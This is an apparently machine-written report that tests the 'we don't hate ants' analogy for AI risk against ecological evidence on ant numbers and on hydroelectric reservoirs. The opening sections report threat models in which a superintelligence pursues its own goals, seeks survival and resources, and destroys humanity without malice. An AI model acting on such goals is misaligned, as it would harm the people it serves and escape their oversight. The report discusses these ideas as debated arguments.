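# The "we don't hate ants" analogy for AI risk, tested against what has happened to ants and other insects

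## The analogy of the ants and the dam, and what it claims

The ant analogy is an argument about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It compares humanity to a colony of ants living on land that people want for something else, usually a reservoir or a road. The builders do not hate the ants, but they build anyway and the ants die. The builders stand for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task.

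People who worry about AI mostly use the analogy to correct the idea, familiar from films, that a machine would turn on its makers because it hates or fears them. The details about ants hardly matter for that purpose. But many listeners, and some of the speakers, also take the analogy to mean that creatures in the ants' position die out when a much stronger species goes about its business. That claim is partly about insects, and people have been killing insects, on purpose and by accident, for long enough to leave a record to test it against.

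### Who told it, and how

An early version of the analogy uses a building instead of a dam. Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, spoke to the journalist Ross Andersen in 2013 for an essay in the magazine Aeon. Dewey argued that a superintelligence busy with a huge engineering project might consider human interests no more than builders consider ant colonies when they put up a building.

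The dam appears in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (Scientific American, October 2015). Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology. He asked his interviewer, David Pogue, whether he would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk just for kicks. Pogue said no. Tegmark then asked him to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric plant that would bring green energy to a large region of the United States, and finding an anthill in the middle of the flood zone just before turning the water on. "It's not that you hate ants," Tegmark said, explaining that Pogue's goals conflicted with the ants' goals and that Pogue had more power.

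Stephen Hawking told nearly the same story that October, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A teacher had asked how to talk to students who think AI warnings are about evil robots. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and gave the example of a hydroelectric project with an anthill in its way. His wording is very close to Tegmark's. Neither builder is evil, though Tegmark's term is "evil ant-killer" and Hawking's is "evil ant-hater". Both projects produce green energy, and both men say it is "too bad for the ants" and finish by hoping that humanity will not end up as "those ants".

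It is unclear who had the story first. *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023), an archived copy of the announcement, gives 27 July 2015 as the day the forum began gathering questions. The answers went up on 8 October. The news agency UPI (2015) reported that Hawking took weeks to compose his replies because he picked words from a screen at about 15 a minute, so he may have written the passage well before the magazine came out, or after. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reposted the answers on his institute's website four days after they went up and introduced Hawking as a member of its scientific advisory board. Either man could have taken the dam story from the other, or both could have taken it from someone else.

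Ten years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison with a skyscraper in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. Yudkowsky has warned about uncontrollable AI since the early 2000s and is co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) lists the interview under 15 October 2025. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the central sentence in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*: when we put a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper".

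### The motive claim and the outcome claim

All these versions make a motive claim, that a powerful agent can destroy a weaker one without any ill will. Some speakers add an outcome claim, that such indifference tends to wipe out the weaker party. The outcome claim does not follow from the motive claim. For example, a driver can kill a hedgehog without hating hedgehogs, but we can infer very little from that about how many hedgehogs there will be in fifty years.

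Tegmark's story contains only the motive claim. He warns that we could end up like the ants in the flood zone, but he gives no probability and makes no claim about ants in general. Hawking is almost as restrained. He wrote that "we're in trouble" if a superintelligent AI's goals differ from ours, but he didn't say how much trouble. In another answer he called the arrival of human-level AI likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". The Independent was less careful. Its news report on the same session, *Stephen Hawking*, ran under a headline in which AI "could wipe out humanity" because humans "will be like ants". The dam passage does not go that far, although a reader who knew Hawking's other warnings could understandably read it that way.

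Hawking gave a separate argument, which didn't mention ants, for expecting harm on a larger scale than one anthill. A biologist had objected that people who fear AI assume a machine will act like a new species competing for the same resources, when it need not have any interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals, but he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent one would probably seek survival and more resources as a step toward whatever goals it had. He wrote that this "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away".

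Other speakers state the outcome claim more plainly. Dewey told Andersen that most goals, if an AI fully pursued them, would leave no room for humans. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, gave a talk on the subject that Davey (2016) reported for Tegmark's institute. In the version TED published, Harris says of ants that "we don't hate them" and that people sometimes take pains not to harm them. But when ants seriously conflict with one of our goals, "we annihilate them without a qualm", and Harris fears that even a slight difference between a machine's goals and ours "could destroy us". Elon Musk was blunter in a 2018 documentary, which Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes. Musk said that if an AI has a goal and humanity is in the way, "it will destroy humanity as a matter of course". His comparison was "We don't hate ants, we're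 just building a road."

In both Harris's and Musk's versions, the ants come to harm only if they are in the way. What happens to a whole population of ants then depends on how much of the land the builders want, which neither man discusses.

Cal Newport's podcast episode *The Case Against Superintelligence* plays a longer excerpt of Yudkowsky's exchange with Klein. Klein asks why the book announces that everyone will die instead of giving everyone a one to four percent chance of dying. Yudkowsky answers that he is extrapolating in a straight line: the AI gets what it most wants, and what it most wants is not us living happily ever after. "So we're dead." Only then does he bring in the ant heap. His claim that everyone will die therefore rests on a premise about what a superintelligence would want and be able to get, and the skyscraper analogy explains why it would not need malice to kill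 us. But he goes on to say that humans have become "more dangerous to the small creatures of the earth than we used to be", because we are doing larger things. That is a historical claim, which can be checked against what has happened to small creatures. It also gives a reason why the damage should grow with the builder's power, which the example of a single anthill does not. Newport, paraphrasing, extends the idea to a superintelligence that dams all the rivers in the world to run its computers.

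Newport rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky never shows how anyone would come to build a superintelligence. That complaint is about whether the dam builders in the analogy would ever exist, and it doesn't address what they would do to the ants.

Cook (2026) accepts the motive claim but sees the danger elsewhere. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, he thinks a superintelligence would probably have no more regard for us than we have for "ants or spiders". In the rest of the title, he blames the killing on "dumb billionaires".

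The most common reply to the analogy is that people have not killed all the ants, or even tried to, and that ants seem to be doing fine. This is an objection to the outcome claim. It doesn't affect the motive claim, since nobody disputes that builders crush nests without hating the ants. How well the reply works depends on whether humanity corresponds to one nest or to ants as a whole, which people have argued over at length on internet forums.

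The two claims also need different amounts of evidence. The motive claim is about what *can* happen, so one clear case, such as any building site, is enough to establish it. The outcome claim is about what *tends* to happen, so supporting it requires knowing how often a stronger party's indifference ends in the weaker party's disappearance. A single extinction would show that this is possible, and a single thriving species would show that it is not inevitable, but either would be little evidence of how likely it is.

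The versions also differ in what the builder knows and intends. Tegmark's plant manager knows about the anthill and goes ahead, but the flooding is still incidental destruction, meaning killing that is a side effect of pursuing some other aim. The dam would work just as well if the ants had already moved out. Harris's word "annihilate" also covers deliberate killing, where the ants themselves are the problem, as when someone puts poison down in a kitchen. This doesn't require hatred either, but the exterminator, unlike the dam builder, has a reason to keep going until no ants are left.

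### Colonies, queens and what it takes to lose a species

Each story is about one nest, called an anthill or a heap. How much losing a nest matters depends on how ants live.

An ant colony consists of one or more queens and their workers, and it lives and reproduces as a unit. The queen lays the eggs. The workers are wingless females, in most species her daughters, who dig the nest, feed the larvae and bring in food. They rarely have offspring of their own. Depending on the species, a full-grown colony may have a few dozen workers or several million. Killing some of the workers does the colony little harm if the queen survives and enough workers remain to feed her. Killing the queen of a single-queen colony usually ends it, though the last workers may take months to die.

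New colonies mostly begin with a mating flight. A mature colony raises a batch of winged young queens and males, typically once a year, and on a suitable day, often a warm one after rain, they leave the nest at about the same time as those of neighbouring colonies. They mate, and the males die soon afterwards. Each mated queen comes down somewhere, sheds her wings and tries to start a nest. In many species she seals herself into a small chamber and raises the first few workers on the reserves in her own body. She stores the sperm from that one day for the rest of her life, which in some species can last more than twenty years. (There are other ways of doing it. Some nests hold many queens, and in some species a queen simply walks off with a party of workers and settles nearby.)

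Nearly all the young queens die before establishing a mature colony. If a colony sends out 200 a year for ten years, and the number of colonies in the district is steady, on average just one of those 2,000 queens survives to head a mature colony. The rest dry out, starve, or get eaten by birds, spiders and other ants. A species that reproduces like this has a great many queens that could settle any vacant patch of ground.

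A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let *N* be the number of colonies in a region, *b* the number of new colonies that the average colony successfully founds in a year, and *d* the share of colonies that die in a year. Next year's number is then

*N* × (1 + *b* − *d*).

For an ant species, losing a nest is rather like losing one animal. Bulldozing a nest lowers *N* by one and leaves *b* and *d* roughly where they were. If the ground is still fit to nest in, a queen from a nearby colony will probably take it over eventually. A reservoir is worse because it permanently reduces the number of colonies the region can hold. Even so, the species survives wherever *b* keeps up with *d*. It goes extinct only if something holds *d* above *b* across its whole range until no colonies remain, or destroys the whole range at once.

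This report distinguishes between decline, local loss and extinction. A species is in decline when its abundance (the number of individuals) or biomass (their total mass) falls but the species is still present. Local loss means that a species disappears from one place but survives in others. Extinction means that its last member has died. Entomologists almost never witness the death of an insect species' last member, so they infer extinction from years of searching without finding the species.

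One of these quantities can fall sharply while another barely changes. In a valley with ten species of ant and 1,000 colonies, a poison that kills 90 percent of each species' colonies may not eliminate any species. A car park built over the only five nests of one rare species removes just half a percent of the colonies, but it eliminates that species from the valley. If the species is endemic, meaning that it lives only in this valley, its local loss is also its extinction. Biomass can also fall while abundance rises. One large ant may weigh as much as a hundred tiny ones, so a place where small ants replace large ones can end up with more ants that weigh less in total.

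A species belongs to a wider taxon, or named group in biological classification. Here that taxon is usually the ant family, Formicidae, which has over 14,000 known species. People who say "ants are doing fine" normally mean the family, which could be doing fine while particular species in it vanish.

Each case in the insect record can therefore be judged on four points: what people wanted, what they destroyed, what happened to the species, and what happened to the wider group. The first bears on the motive claim and the other three on the outcome claim. In Tegmark's dam example, people wanted electricity and drowned one nest. He names no species, but an anthill that happens to be in a flood zone most likely belongs to a common one, which would survive on the hills around the water. The loss to the ant family would be too small to measure. The example illustrates the motive claim very well,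 but it supports the outcome claim only if humanity is comparable to the single nest rather than to the species or the family.

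## How many ants there are, and whether the number is falling

People who say that ants are doing fine are usually thinking of how many there are. Until 2022 the published figures were close to guesswork. In the 1990s the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson estimated that there were about 10 quadrillion ants (a quadrillion is a million billion) by taking an older estimate of a billion billion insects in the world and assuming that one in a hundred was an ant. To get the older estimate, its author had applied insect densities from south-east England to the Earth's entire land surface, and he trusted the result only to within a factor of a hundred. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, traced the first published figure, one quadrillion, to a children's book from 1983 that gave no calculation.

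### From leaf litter to 20 quadrillion

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) uses ant counts from 489 studies in which researchers sampled ants by a standard method and reported how much sampling they did. Of these, 465 covered ants on the ground, at 1,306 places, and 24 covered ants in trees.

The ground studies used two methods. In leaf-litter sampling, a researcher gathers the dead leaves from a measured patch of ground and extracts at least 90 percent of the ants in them, which gives a density in ants per square metre. The other method is the pitfall trap, often a plastic cup sunk in the soil, which catches whatever walks into it. A pitfall catch depends on how much the ants move about as well as on how many there are, and nobody can say exactly what area of ground it represents. Schultheiss and colleagues therefore used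 trap data only to compare one kind of place with another and left it out of the global total, even though it made up two thirds of their ground data.

To estimate the total, the researchers grouped the litter samples by biome, a broad type of natural region such as tropical savanna or temperate forest. They averaged the ant density in each biome, giving more weight to studies with more samples, and multiplied the average by the biome's area. At 40 ants per square metre, for example, ten million square kilometres of forest would hold 0.4 quadrillion ants. The biomes added up to 3 quadrillion ants on the ground.

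Schultheiss and colleagues estimated the number of tree-dwelling ants separately. Researchers sample these ants by blowing an insecticide fog into the canopy and counting those that drop onto sheets or into funnels below. The team scaled these counts up by area too, for forests only, and warned that the result was just a rough indication. Working back from their final total gives about 1.4 quadrillion tree-dwelling ants.

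Both methods mostly catch foragers, the workers that leave the nest to look for food. From published studies of colonies, Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that foragers make up only about 22 percent of a colony, so they scaled up the sum to include the ants at home:

(3.0 + 1.4) × 100/22 ≈ 20 quadrillion.

This last step matters most. 78 percent of the ants in the headline figure were not sampled but inferred from the average forager share in a limited number of colonies. If the true share were 11 percent, the total would be 40 quadrillion. Schultheiss and colleagues think their correction is, if anything, too small, because not all foragers are out of the nest at the same time.

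"The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth" takes the average dry weight of a worker as 1.24 milligrams and assumes that half of it is carbon. Multiplying 0.62 milligrams by 19.8 quadrillion ants gives 12.3 million tonnes of carbon, which is more than all wild birds and mammals together and about a fifth of the figure for humanity. There are about 2.5 million ants per person.

The paper gives the total as 19.8 quadrillion, plus or minus 5 quadrillion, and the carbon as 12.3 million tonnes, plus or minus 3.1 million. These ranges reflect only how much the samples varied within each biome, not uncertainty about the 22 percent or the weight of an average ant.

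### Where the ants are, and where few people have looked

Most ants live in the tropics. Tropical moist forests and tropical savannas cover about 38 percent of the land that ants inhabit but hold 61 percent of the ground-dwelling foragers. Leaf litter in tropical and subtropical forests and grasslands holds about twice as many ants per square metre as litter in their temperate counterparts. Litter in forests, including plantations, holds four times as many ants per square metre as litter in shrublands.

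Arid shrubland has some of the lowest densities of ants in leaf litter but some of the highest catches in pitfall traps, possibly because ants move around more on open ground and so fall into traps more often. Trap catches are lowest in urban green spaces, at about a sixth of those in savanna.

The samples have large geographic gaps. Schultheiss and colleagues found barely any data for central Africa, which is rich in ant species, or for most of Central Asia. Australia, Europe and southern South America have plenty of pitfall data but hardly any litter samples. The total also leaves out ants in boreal forests and mangroves, ants that live and forage underground, and all eggs, larvae, queens and males, and counting these could only raise it.

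In a commentary in the same journal a few weeks later, Fayle and Klimes agreed that the figure is almost certainly too low, pointing in particular to ants in the trees. Most researchers fog the canopy from the ground, and the fog may not reach the top. In one Bornean forest, a team that fogged every layer of the canopy found 806 ants per square metre, while fogging from the ground at the same location had found 40. The figures for ants on the ground may also be too low. Schultheiss and colleagues reported densities of 28 to 58 ants per square metre in tropical forest litter, but another worldwide survey, which included the soil beneath, found about 1,000.

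Fayle and Klimes also gave one reason why the figure could be too high. People have modified 55 percent of the world's ice-free land habitat, and ant researchers probably prefer to work in the less disturbed parts. If so, multiplying the densities they measured by the area of a whole biome treats farmland as if it had as many ants as the forest it replaced. This objection matters more than the others for the ant analogy, because the ants counted in error would be the ones that human activity had removed.

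### A second estimate

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates the mass of all land arthropods, a group that includes insects, spiders, mites and centipedes, using about 7,000 measurements from about 500 sites. It treats cropland and pasture as separate biomes, which partly answers the objection about farmland.

"The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods" (Rosenberg et al., 2023) estimates the dry mass of arthropods in soil and litter at about 200 million tonnes, within a factor of two. Ants make up about 10 percent of that, or 20 million tonnes. Its separate estimate for ants is about 25 million tonnes, with a range of 10 to 50 million. About half of dry mass is carbon, so 20 to 25 million tonnes of ants contain 10 to 12.5 million tonnes of carbon, close to the 12.3 million that Schultheiss and colleagues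 calculated.

The match is partly luck. Schultheiss and colleagues included ants in trees, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not. Taking the tree ants out of the first estimate leaves 3 × 100/22, or about 14 quadrillion ants, which makes the comparison less neat:

| Estimate | Ants (quadrillion) | Dry mass (million tonnes) | Carbon (million tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schultheiss and colleagues, all ants | 20 | 25 | 12.3 |
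| Schultheiss and colleagues, without tree ants | 14 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, without tree ants | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate nearly four times as many ground ants as Schultheiss and colleagues, but only about one and a half times the mass, so their average ant must be lighter. They suggested that this is because Schultheiss and colleagues averaged the body weights of 534 species, from 0.004 to 57 milligrams, without allowing for how common each species is. A rare, heavy species therefore counted as much as a common, light one. In whole communities that researchers had both counted and weighed, the average soil ant weighed 0.84 milligrams, compared with 1.24 milligrams from the species average.

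These differences are within Rosenberg and colleagues' uncertainty range, which is 10 to 90 quadrillion for the number of ground ants. The two teams roughly agree on the total weight of the world's ants, but much less closely on how many there are.

### Looking for a trend

A single count can't show whether the number of ants is rising or falling. This one also averages samples from many decades, so it doesn't give the number at any particular date. When The Washington Post asked whether ants are declining, in a story that the Press Herald reprinted, Schultheiss answered, "To be honest, we have no idea." His co-author Sabine Nooten said the team had not yet tried to measure change over time but would do so next.

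Repeating the estimate would not quickly settle whether ants are declining. If another team repeated it in twenty years, with fresh samples and the same precision, each total would have a standard error of about a quarter of its value. The second total would have to be less than half the first to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that ants had declined at all.

There are so many ants that the family is nowhere near extinction. If ants were declining by one percent a year, they would take about 300 years to fall from 20 quadrillion to one quadrillion, but they would lose half their number in the first 70 years. Such a decline could be under way now, unnoticed. Abundance is also little protection against decline. *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss* compiles data on 923 insect communities on land and reports that the species that were most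 common at the start fell the most on average.

Finding a trend requires either returning to the same places or reconstructing the past from old collections. In *Long-term trends in the occupancy of ants* (2021), Sheard, Rahbek and colleagues reconstructed the past for Denmark. They combined museum specimens, private collections, a field course and the Ant Hunt, in which families and schools put out bait, to get 4,597 records from 1900 to 2019. They divided the country into squares ten kilometres across and estimated the share of squares where each species lived, called its occupancy, for every decade.

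In old records, a species seems to spread whenever people collect more. Sheard and colleagues used a statistical model that separately estimates the probability that a species lives in a square and the probability that a visitor records it if it does. For instance, if a species occupies 60 percent of squares and visitors to those squares record it half the time, it will turn up on only 30 percent of visits. With enough repeat visits, the model can distinguish this species from one that occupies 30 percent of squares and is recorded on every visit to them.

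Of the 29 species with enough records to model, five increased, four declined, six fluctuated, and 14 were stable. Another 22 species had too few records. Some changes were drastic. *Myrmica sabuleti*, an ant of dry open ground, fell from 70 percent of squares in the 1940s to 5 percent in the 2010s. *Formica uralensis*, which lives in bogs, rose from 5 percent to 35 percent over the whole period.

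Sheard and colleagues called a species "stable" if they could not say with at least 80 percent confidence that its occupancy had changed, so some of the 14 stable species may have changed a good deal. Occupancy is also only a rough measure of abundance, because a square with one nest counts the same as a square with ten thousand. A species could lose most of its colonies without disappearing from a single square.

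Kaspari, Bujan and colleagues (2019), in *Species energy and Thermal Performance Theory predict 20-yr changes*, returned to 34 North American sites, from deserts to hardwood forests, that they had first surveyed between 1994 and 1997. At each site they counted the colonies in 30 one-metre plots, using the same methods as before. Counting colonies avoids a weakness of the Danish data, which come mostly from collected workers.

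Colony numbers fell at 13 of the 34 sites. The changes ranged from 52 fewer nests in an Alabama forest to 61 more in a North Carolina one, with no consistent trend. Sites that had warmed by up to one degree Celsius tended to gain nests, and beyond that the numbers dropped off. This is the best evidence that in some places ant numbers are not falling, but the sites were mostly in large protected areas, away from the farms and towns where researchers often report insect declines. With only two surveys, twenty years apart, Kaspari and colleagues could not tell a lasting change from a good or bad year.

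The ant species found in one place can vary a lot from year to year. *Insect Diversity in Eastern Mediterranean Maquis Exhibits Extensive Variation* reports that sampling in Mediterranean scrub found between 31 and 36 ant species each year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but only 38 percent of all the species turned up in all three years. Changes in sampling method can distort comparisons between years just as much. One team reported that climate change had altered the ants of a cloud forest within a decade. In *Reported climate change impacts on cloud forest ants*, Klimes, Bishop and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the shift to differences in sampling methods and effort.

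Surveys have found losses in some places. *Presence after three decades of red wood ants* (van Buggenum, 2022) records a 43 percent fall in red wood ant nest mounds in a heavily farmed part of the south-eastern Netherlands, from 280 in 1990 to 160 in 2020. Van Buggenum called for more long-term monitoring in Europe, partly just to detect trends.

Most ants live in the tropics, so tropical evidence matters most, but there is little of it. *Abundance, occurrence and time series* (2023), which reports on social insects monitored in a Panamanian rainforest from 2009 to 2021, describes long-term data on social insects in such forests as "crucially lacking". It found signs of decline in the workers of litter ants, while the winged adults of army ants stayed relatively stable. In Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, *Long-term impacts of forest fragmentation and land use change on ant community* found a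 significant fall in canopy ants by 2019, but an increase in litter ants in disturbed habitats. Sampling only the litter would have missed the decline in the canopy.

Trends in temperate ants are a poor guide to trends in tropical ones. The review *The response of ants to climate change* concludes that rising temperatures will probably harm species in the tropics, and those that live in the canopy and leaf litter. Temperate species, and those that can shelter in cool soil, may be unaffected or benefit. Ant numbers could therefore stay steady in Denmark and North America while falling in the tropics, where there are far more ants.

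### What it would take to call ants stable

To show that ants as a whole are stable, researchers would need to sample the same sites by the same method over decades, in enough years to average out the good and bad ones. The sites would have to include the tropics and farmland in reasonable proportion, and the samples would have to cover soil, litter and canopy. The results would also have to rule out an important decline, not just show no trend, because a small or noisy survey would find no trend even if ants were declining. To exclude a fall of more than 10 percent, for example, the whole uncertainty range for the change would have to lie above -10 percent.

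No such evidence exists for ants, and it would be hard to assemble from existing records. *DNA Barcode Reference Library for European Ants* lists 587 native ant species in Europe, and the 29 that Sheard and colleagues modelled in Denmark are about 5 percent of them. Entomologists know far more about some other insects. According to the University of Jena's *Fewer ground beetles in Germany*, a team used more than 600,000 records to calculate trends for 383 ground beetle species in Germany, about 130 times the number of records in the Danish ant study.

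The number of ant records is growing, but most were not collected to measure trends. *Urban ants of Italy from a long-term community science-based dataset* describes a schools project that gathered 4,698 records between 2011 and 2024, with effort that rose and fell with the number of schools taking part. Many other records are hard to find. In *Data source effects on the perceived distribution of ant diversity*, Vilaça, Gomes and colleagues (2026) found that the global databases held only about a tenth as many ant records for one Brazilian mountain range as the regional ones did.

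Researchers can track changes in arthropod numbers by sampling the same sites repeatedly. *Stability in the face of global decline* describes a survey in the Azores that sampled ground and canopy arthropods at the same 30 forest sites in three campaigns between 1999 and 2023. But it covers only the native forests of seven islands, and nobody has done a similar survey of ants across the tropics.

Researchers would also need figures for each species, since the total can hold steady while some species decline. For example, the University of Illinois' *Large concerns for small ants* (2023) describes a decline in Florida's native leaf-litter ants as introduced ones have spread.

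Data are scarce because, as the ant biologist Evan Economo said in the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*, "with few exceptions, we haven't been directly monitoring populations over time". In Fiji, Economo's team instead inferred past population sizes from the genomes of museum specimens. Their paper, *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025), reports that 79 percent of Fiji's endemic ant species are in decline. Nobody has yet done the same for the ants of a continent.

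## What real hydroelectric dams have done to ants

In the analogy, the dam floods an anthill. A real dam in hilly country also turns hilltops into islands, where some ants survive. Because a reservoir's islands all form within the same few years and vary in size, ecologists use them to study what happens to animals whose habitat suddenly shrinks. Several teams found that some kinds of ants disappeared from the islands while others became far more crowded than in the forest on the shore.

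### Leafcutter ants at Lago Guri

The best-known case is Lago Guri, a hydroelectric reservoir of 4,300 square kilometres in the Venezuelan state of Bolívar. The ecologist John Terborgh and his colleagues used its islands to study why plant-eating animals don't strip forests bare. Some ecologists think predators keep plant-eaters' numbers down, while others put more weight on plants' toxins and other chemical defences. If predators matter most, plant-eaters should multiply where predators are missing.

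*Ecological meltdown in predator-free forest fragments* (Terborgh et al., *Science*, 2001) describes small islands of 0.25 to 0.9 hectares, the largest not much bigger than a football pitch. The islands had no predators of vertebrates, but they did have birds, lizards, frogs and spiders that eat invertebrates. They also had rodents, howler monkeys, iguanas and leafcutter ants, all at 10 to 100 times their density on the nearby mainland.

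Leafcutters cut pieces out of living leaves and carry them underground to grow the fungus that feeds the colony. The leafcutters at Guri belong to the genus *Atta*, whose mature colonies can have millions of workers. In *Variation in leaf-cutter ant (Atta sp.) densities in forest isolates* (2000), Rao counted 5.6 mature colonies per hectare on small islands, 2.3 on medium ones and 0.72 on large ones. Rao searched 5.5 hectares on the mainland and found none.

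A count of zero doesn't mean that the mainland had no leafcutters. If colonies are scattered at random, finding none in 5.5 hectares rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a density above about 0.55 per hectare. The small islands therefore had at least ten times the mainland density, which fits the range that Terborgh's team gave. (The two results are not independent, since Rao and Terborgh worked together at Guri.)

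These figures are densities, and a reservoir can raise the density of ants on its islands while greatly reducing their total number. Suppose a 100-hectare forest has 0.5 leafcutter colonies per hectare, and the water covers all but one hectare, which ends up with 5.6 colonies. The density has risen elevenfold, but the number of colonies has fallen from 50 to about six.

### Why the islands had so many

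Rao's explanation was that the islands lacked the animals that kill young colonies. Newly founded colonies, unlike mature ones, occurred at higher densities on the larger landmasses. So the mainland had enough queens trying to start nests, but few of their colonies lived to maturity.

To test whether predators were responsible, Rao put wire-mesh cages over some new and young colonies and left others open. The caged colonies survived better at every site. The open colonies survived much less often on large landmasses than on small islands. A survey of burrows suggested that armadillos, which dig up ants' nests, were more common on the larger landmasses.

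The cages make this much better evidence than the colony counts alone. Small islands differ from the mainland in many ways, including more wind, light and forest edge, any of which could affect ants. A cage changes little except what can reach the nest. But the experiment doesn't show that predators account for the whole difference in density, and Rao called reduced predation only "a potentially important factor".

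Balbina, a reservoir in the central Brazilian Amazon with more than 3,500 islands, complicates the explanation. Leafcutters are absent from more of the small islands there, but where they occur, their colonies are denser than in large forests, as at Guri. Yet armadillos are more abundant on Balbina's small islands, apparently because the large predators that eat them are missing, so a shortage of armadillos can't be the reason for the dense colonies. The reason may be food, since the small islands have more pioneer trees, the fast-growing species that come up in sunlit gaps and edges, and leafcutters tend to like their leaves. Guri's smallest islands may have been unable to support armadillos at all, while Balbina's mostly can. In that case, predators could explain the dense colonies at Guri and food those at Balbina.

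### What the leafcutters did to the forest

The crowded ants damaged the forest they lived in. Rao, Terborgh and Nuñez (2001), in *Increased herbivory in forest isolates*, first tested which of 43 common tree species the leafcutters preferred, then counted young trees in plots on small, medium and large landmasses. On the medium and large ones, few of the young trees were species the ants preferred. On the small islands, saplings of the less preferred species were scarce too, as one would expect if the ants had run short of their favourites and started cutting the others.

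Rao and colleagues also found fewer adult trees of the preferred species where leafcutters foraged than in plots without an active colony. That comparison is harder to interpret, because an adult tree may be much older than the reservoir. The sapling results also don't isolate the effect of the ants, because the small islands had extra howler monkeys and iguanas, which also eat leaves.

If too few saplings survive to replace the old trees, the forest will thin out and the leafcutters will eventually have less to eat, so their high density might not last. In a sense, the dam was good for the few colonies that happened to be on a hilltop, and anyone who counted nests on a small Guri island in the 1990s would have concluded that it had been good for leafcutters as a whole.

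### Species missing from islands in Brazil and China

Tropical ants that depend on just one or a few kinds of plant fared worse than leafcutters, which use many kinds of tree. The plants grow hollow chambers where the ants nest, and in return the ants attack insects that come to eat the leaves. Emer, Venticinque and Fonseca (2013), in *Effects of Dam-Induced Landscape Fragmentation on Amazonian Ant–Plant Mutualistic Networks*, compared these partnerships on Balbina's islands, along the lake shore and in undisturbed forest. They did the fieldwork in 2009 and 2010, about twenty years after the dam began operating. At each of 31 sites, they searched a strip 600 metres long and five metres wide and recorded every such plant and the ants in it.

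| | Undisturbed forest | Lake shore | Islands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Specialist ant species, all sites together | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Opportunist ant species, all sites together | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Plants with no ants | 18% | 7% | 34% |

The islands had fewer than half as many specialist species as the forest, even though the team searched more than three times as many sites on the islands. The opportunists normally nest on the ground, in hollow twigs or in nests they build themselves, and move into a plant when its usual ants are gone. They do little or nothing to defend it. The islands and the forest each had 15 ant species when both groups are counted, so a total species count would have shown no loss.

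Emer and colleagues traced one of the losses to flooding of the low ground where shrubs of the genus *Maieta* grew. The shrubs' main ant partner, *Pheidole minutula*, disappeared with them. Recolonising an island is difficult because the plant and the ant both have to get there. Small forest birds spread most of the seeds and may be reluctant to cross open water, and the queens of some of these ants probably don't fly far. A plant that arrives without its ants does badly. In an earlier experiment, *Maieta* plants without ants produced 45 times fewer fruits than plants with them.

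Water seems to be a worse barrier than farmland. Earlier researchers compared four one-hectare patches of Amazonian forest, which had been surrounded by old fields for 25 years, with continuous forest nearby. They found no significant difference in the number or variety of these ants and plants, although with only four patches they could easily have missed one. In *Life history induces markedly divergent insect responses to habitat loss*, Colares, Peres and Dambros (2025) set sticky traps on floats at Balbina, up to four kilometres from the islands. Large land insects were more likely than small ones to cross the water. The team did not report on ants separately, but if the same holds for them, species with small queens will find the islands hardest to reach.

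The specialists missing from the island plots still live in the forest nearby, so these are local losses, not extinctions. Much of that forest has been a reserve since 1990. The reserve covers about 9,400 square kilometres, three or four times the area of forest flooded, and according to Colares and colleagues it was meant to make up for some of the habitat the dam destroyed.

Thousand Island Lake in eastern China is older, created by a dam built in 1959. Zhao, Dunn and colleagues, in *Island area, not isolation, drives taxonomic, phylogenetic and functional diversity of ants*, sampled 33 of its islands and concluded that an island's size affected the diversity of its ants, but its distance from other land did not. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial patterns and influencing factors of ground ant species diversity*, also found that size was the main influence on the number of species.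 The species on small islands were to some extent a subset of those on large ones, which the researchers took as a sign of selective extinction, meaning that the small islands lost some species more readily than others after the flood.

That reading is plausible, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it. A small patch of unbroken forest also has fewer ant species than a large one, so some of the "missing" species may never have lived on those hilltops. Most of the difference between islands at Thousand Island Lake came from one species replacing another, not from species disappearing. The same doubt applies to Balbina, where researchers compared the islands with forest elsewhere, not with the same hills before the flood. Repeated surveys around a dam would be more convincing. Fernandes and de Souza (2018) published such records in *Dataset of long-term monitoring of ground-dwelling ants*, covering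 30 plots near the Santo Antônio dam on Brazil's Madeira River, up to four kilometres from the bank.

None of these studies reports that a dam drove an ant species extinct, but they could hardly have detected such an extinction. A species that lived only in the valley bottom would have vanished when the water rose, and unless somebody had collected it beforehand, nobody would know it had existed.

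### How much ant habitat dams have taken

Emer and colleagues estimated that the Balbina reservoir directly destroyed 38.9 million ant-plants, based on a density of 124.3 per hectare in undisturbed forest and the 312,900 hectares of forest it flooded. They called this the loss of 38.9 million partnerships, but 18 percent of the plants in undisturbed forest had no ants. A closer estimate is about 32 million partnerships, each between a plant and the ant colony it housed.

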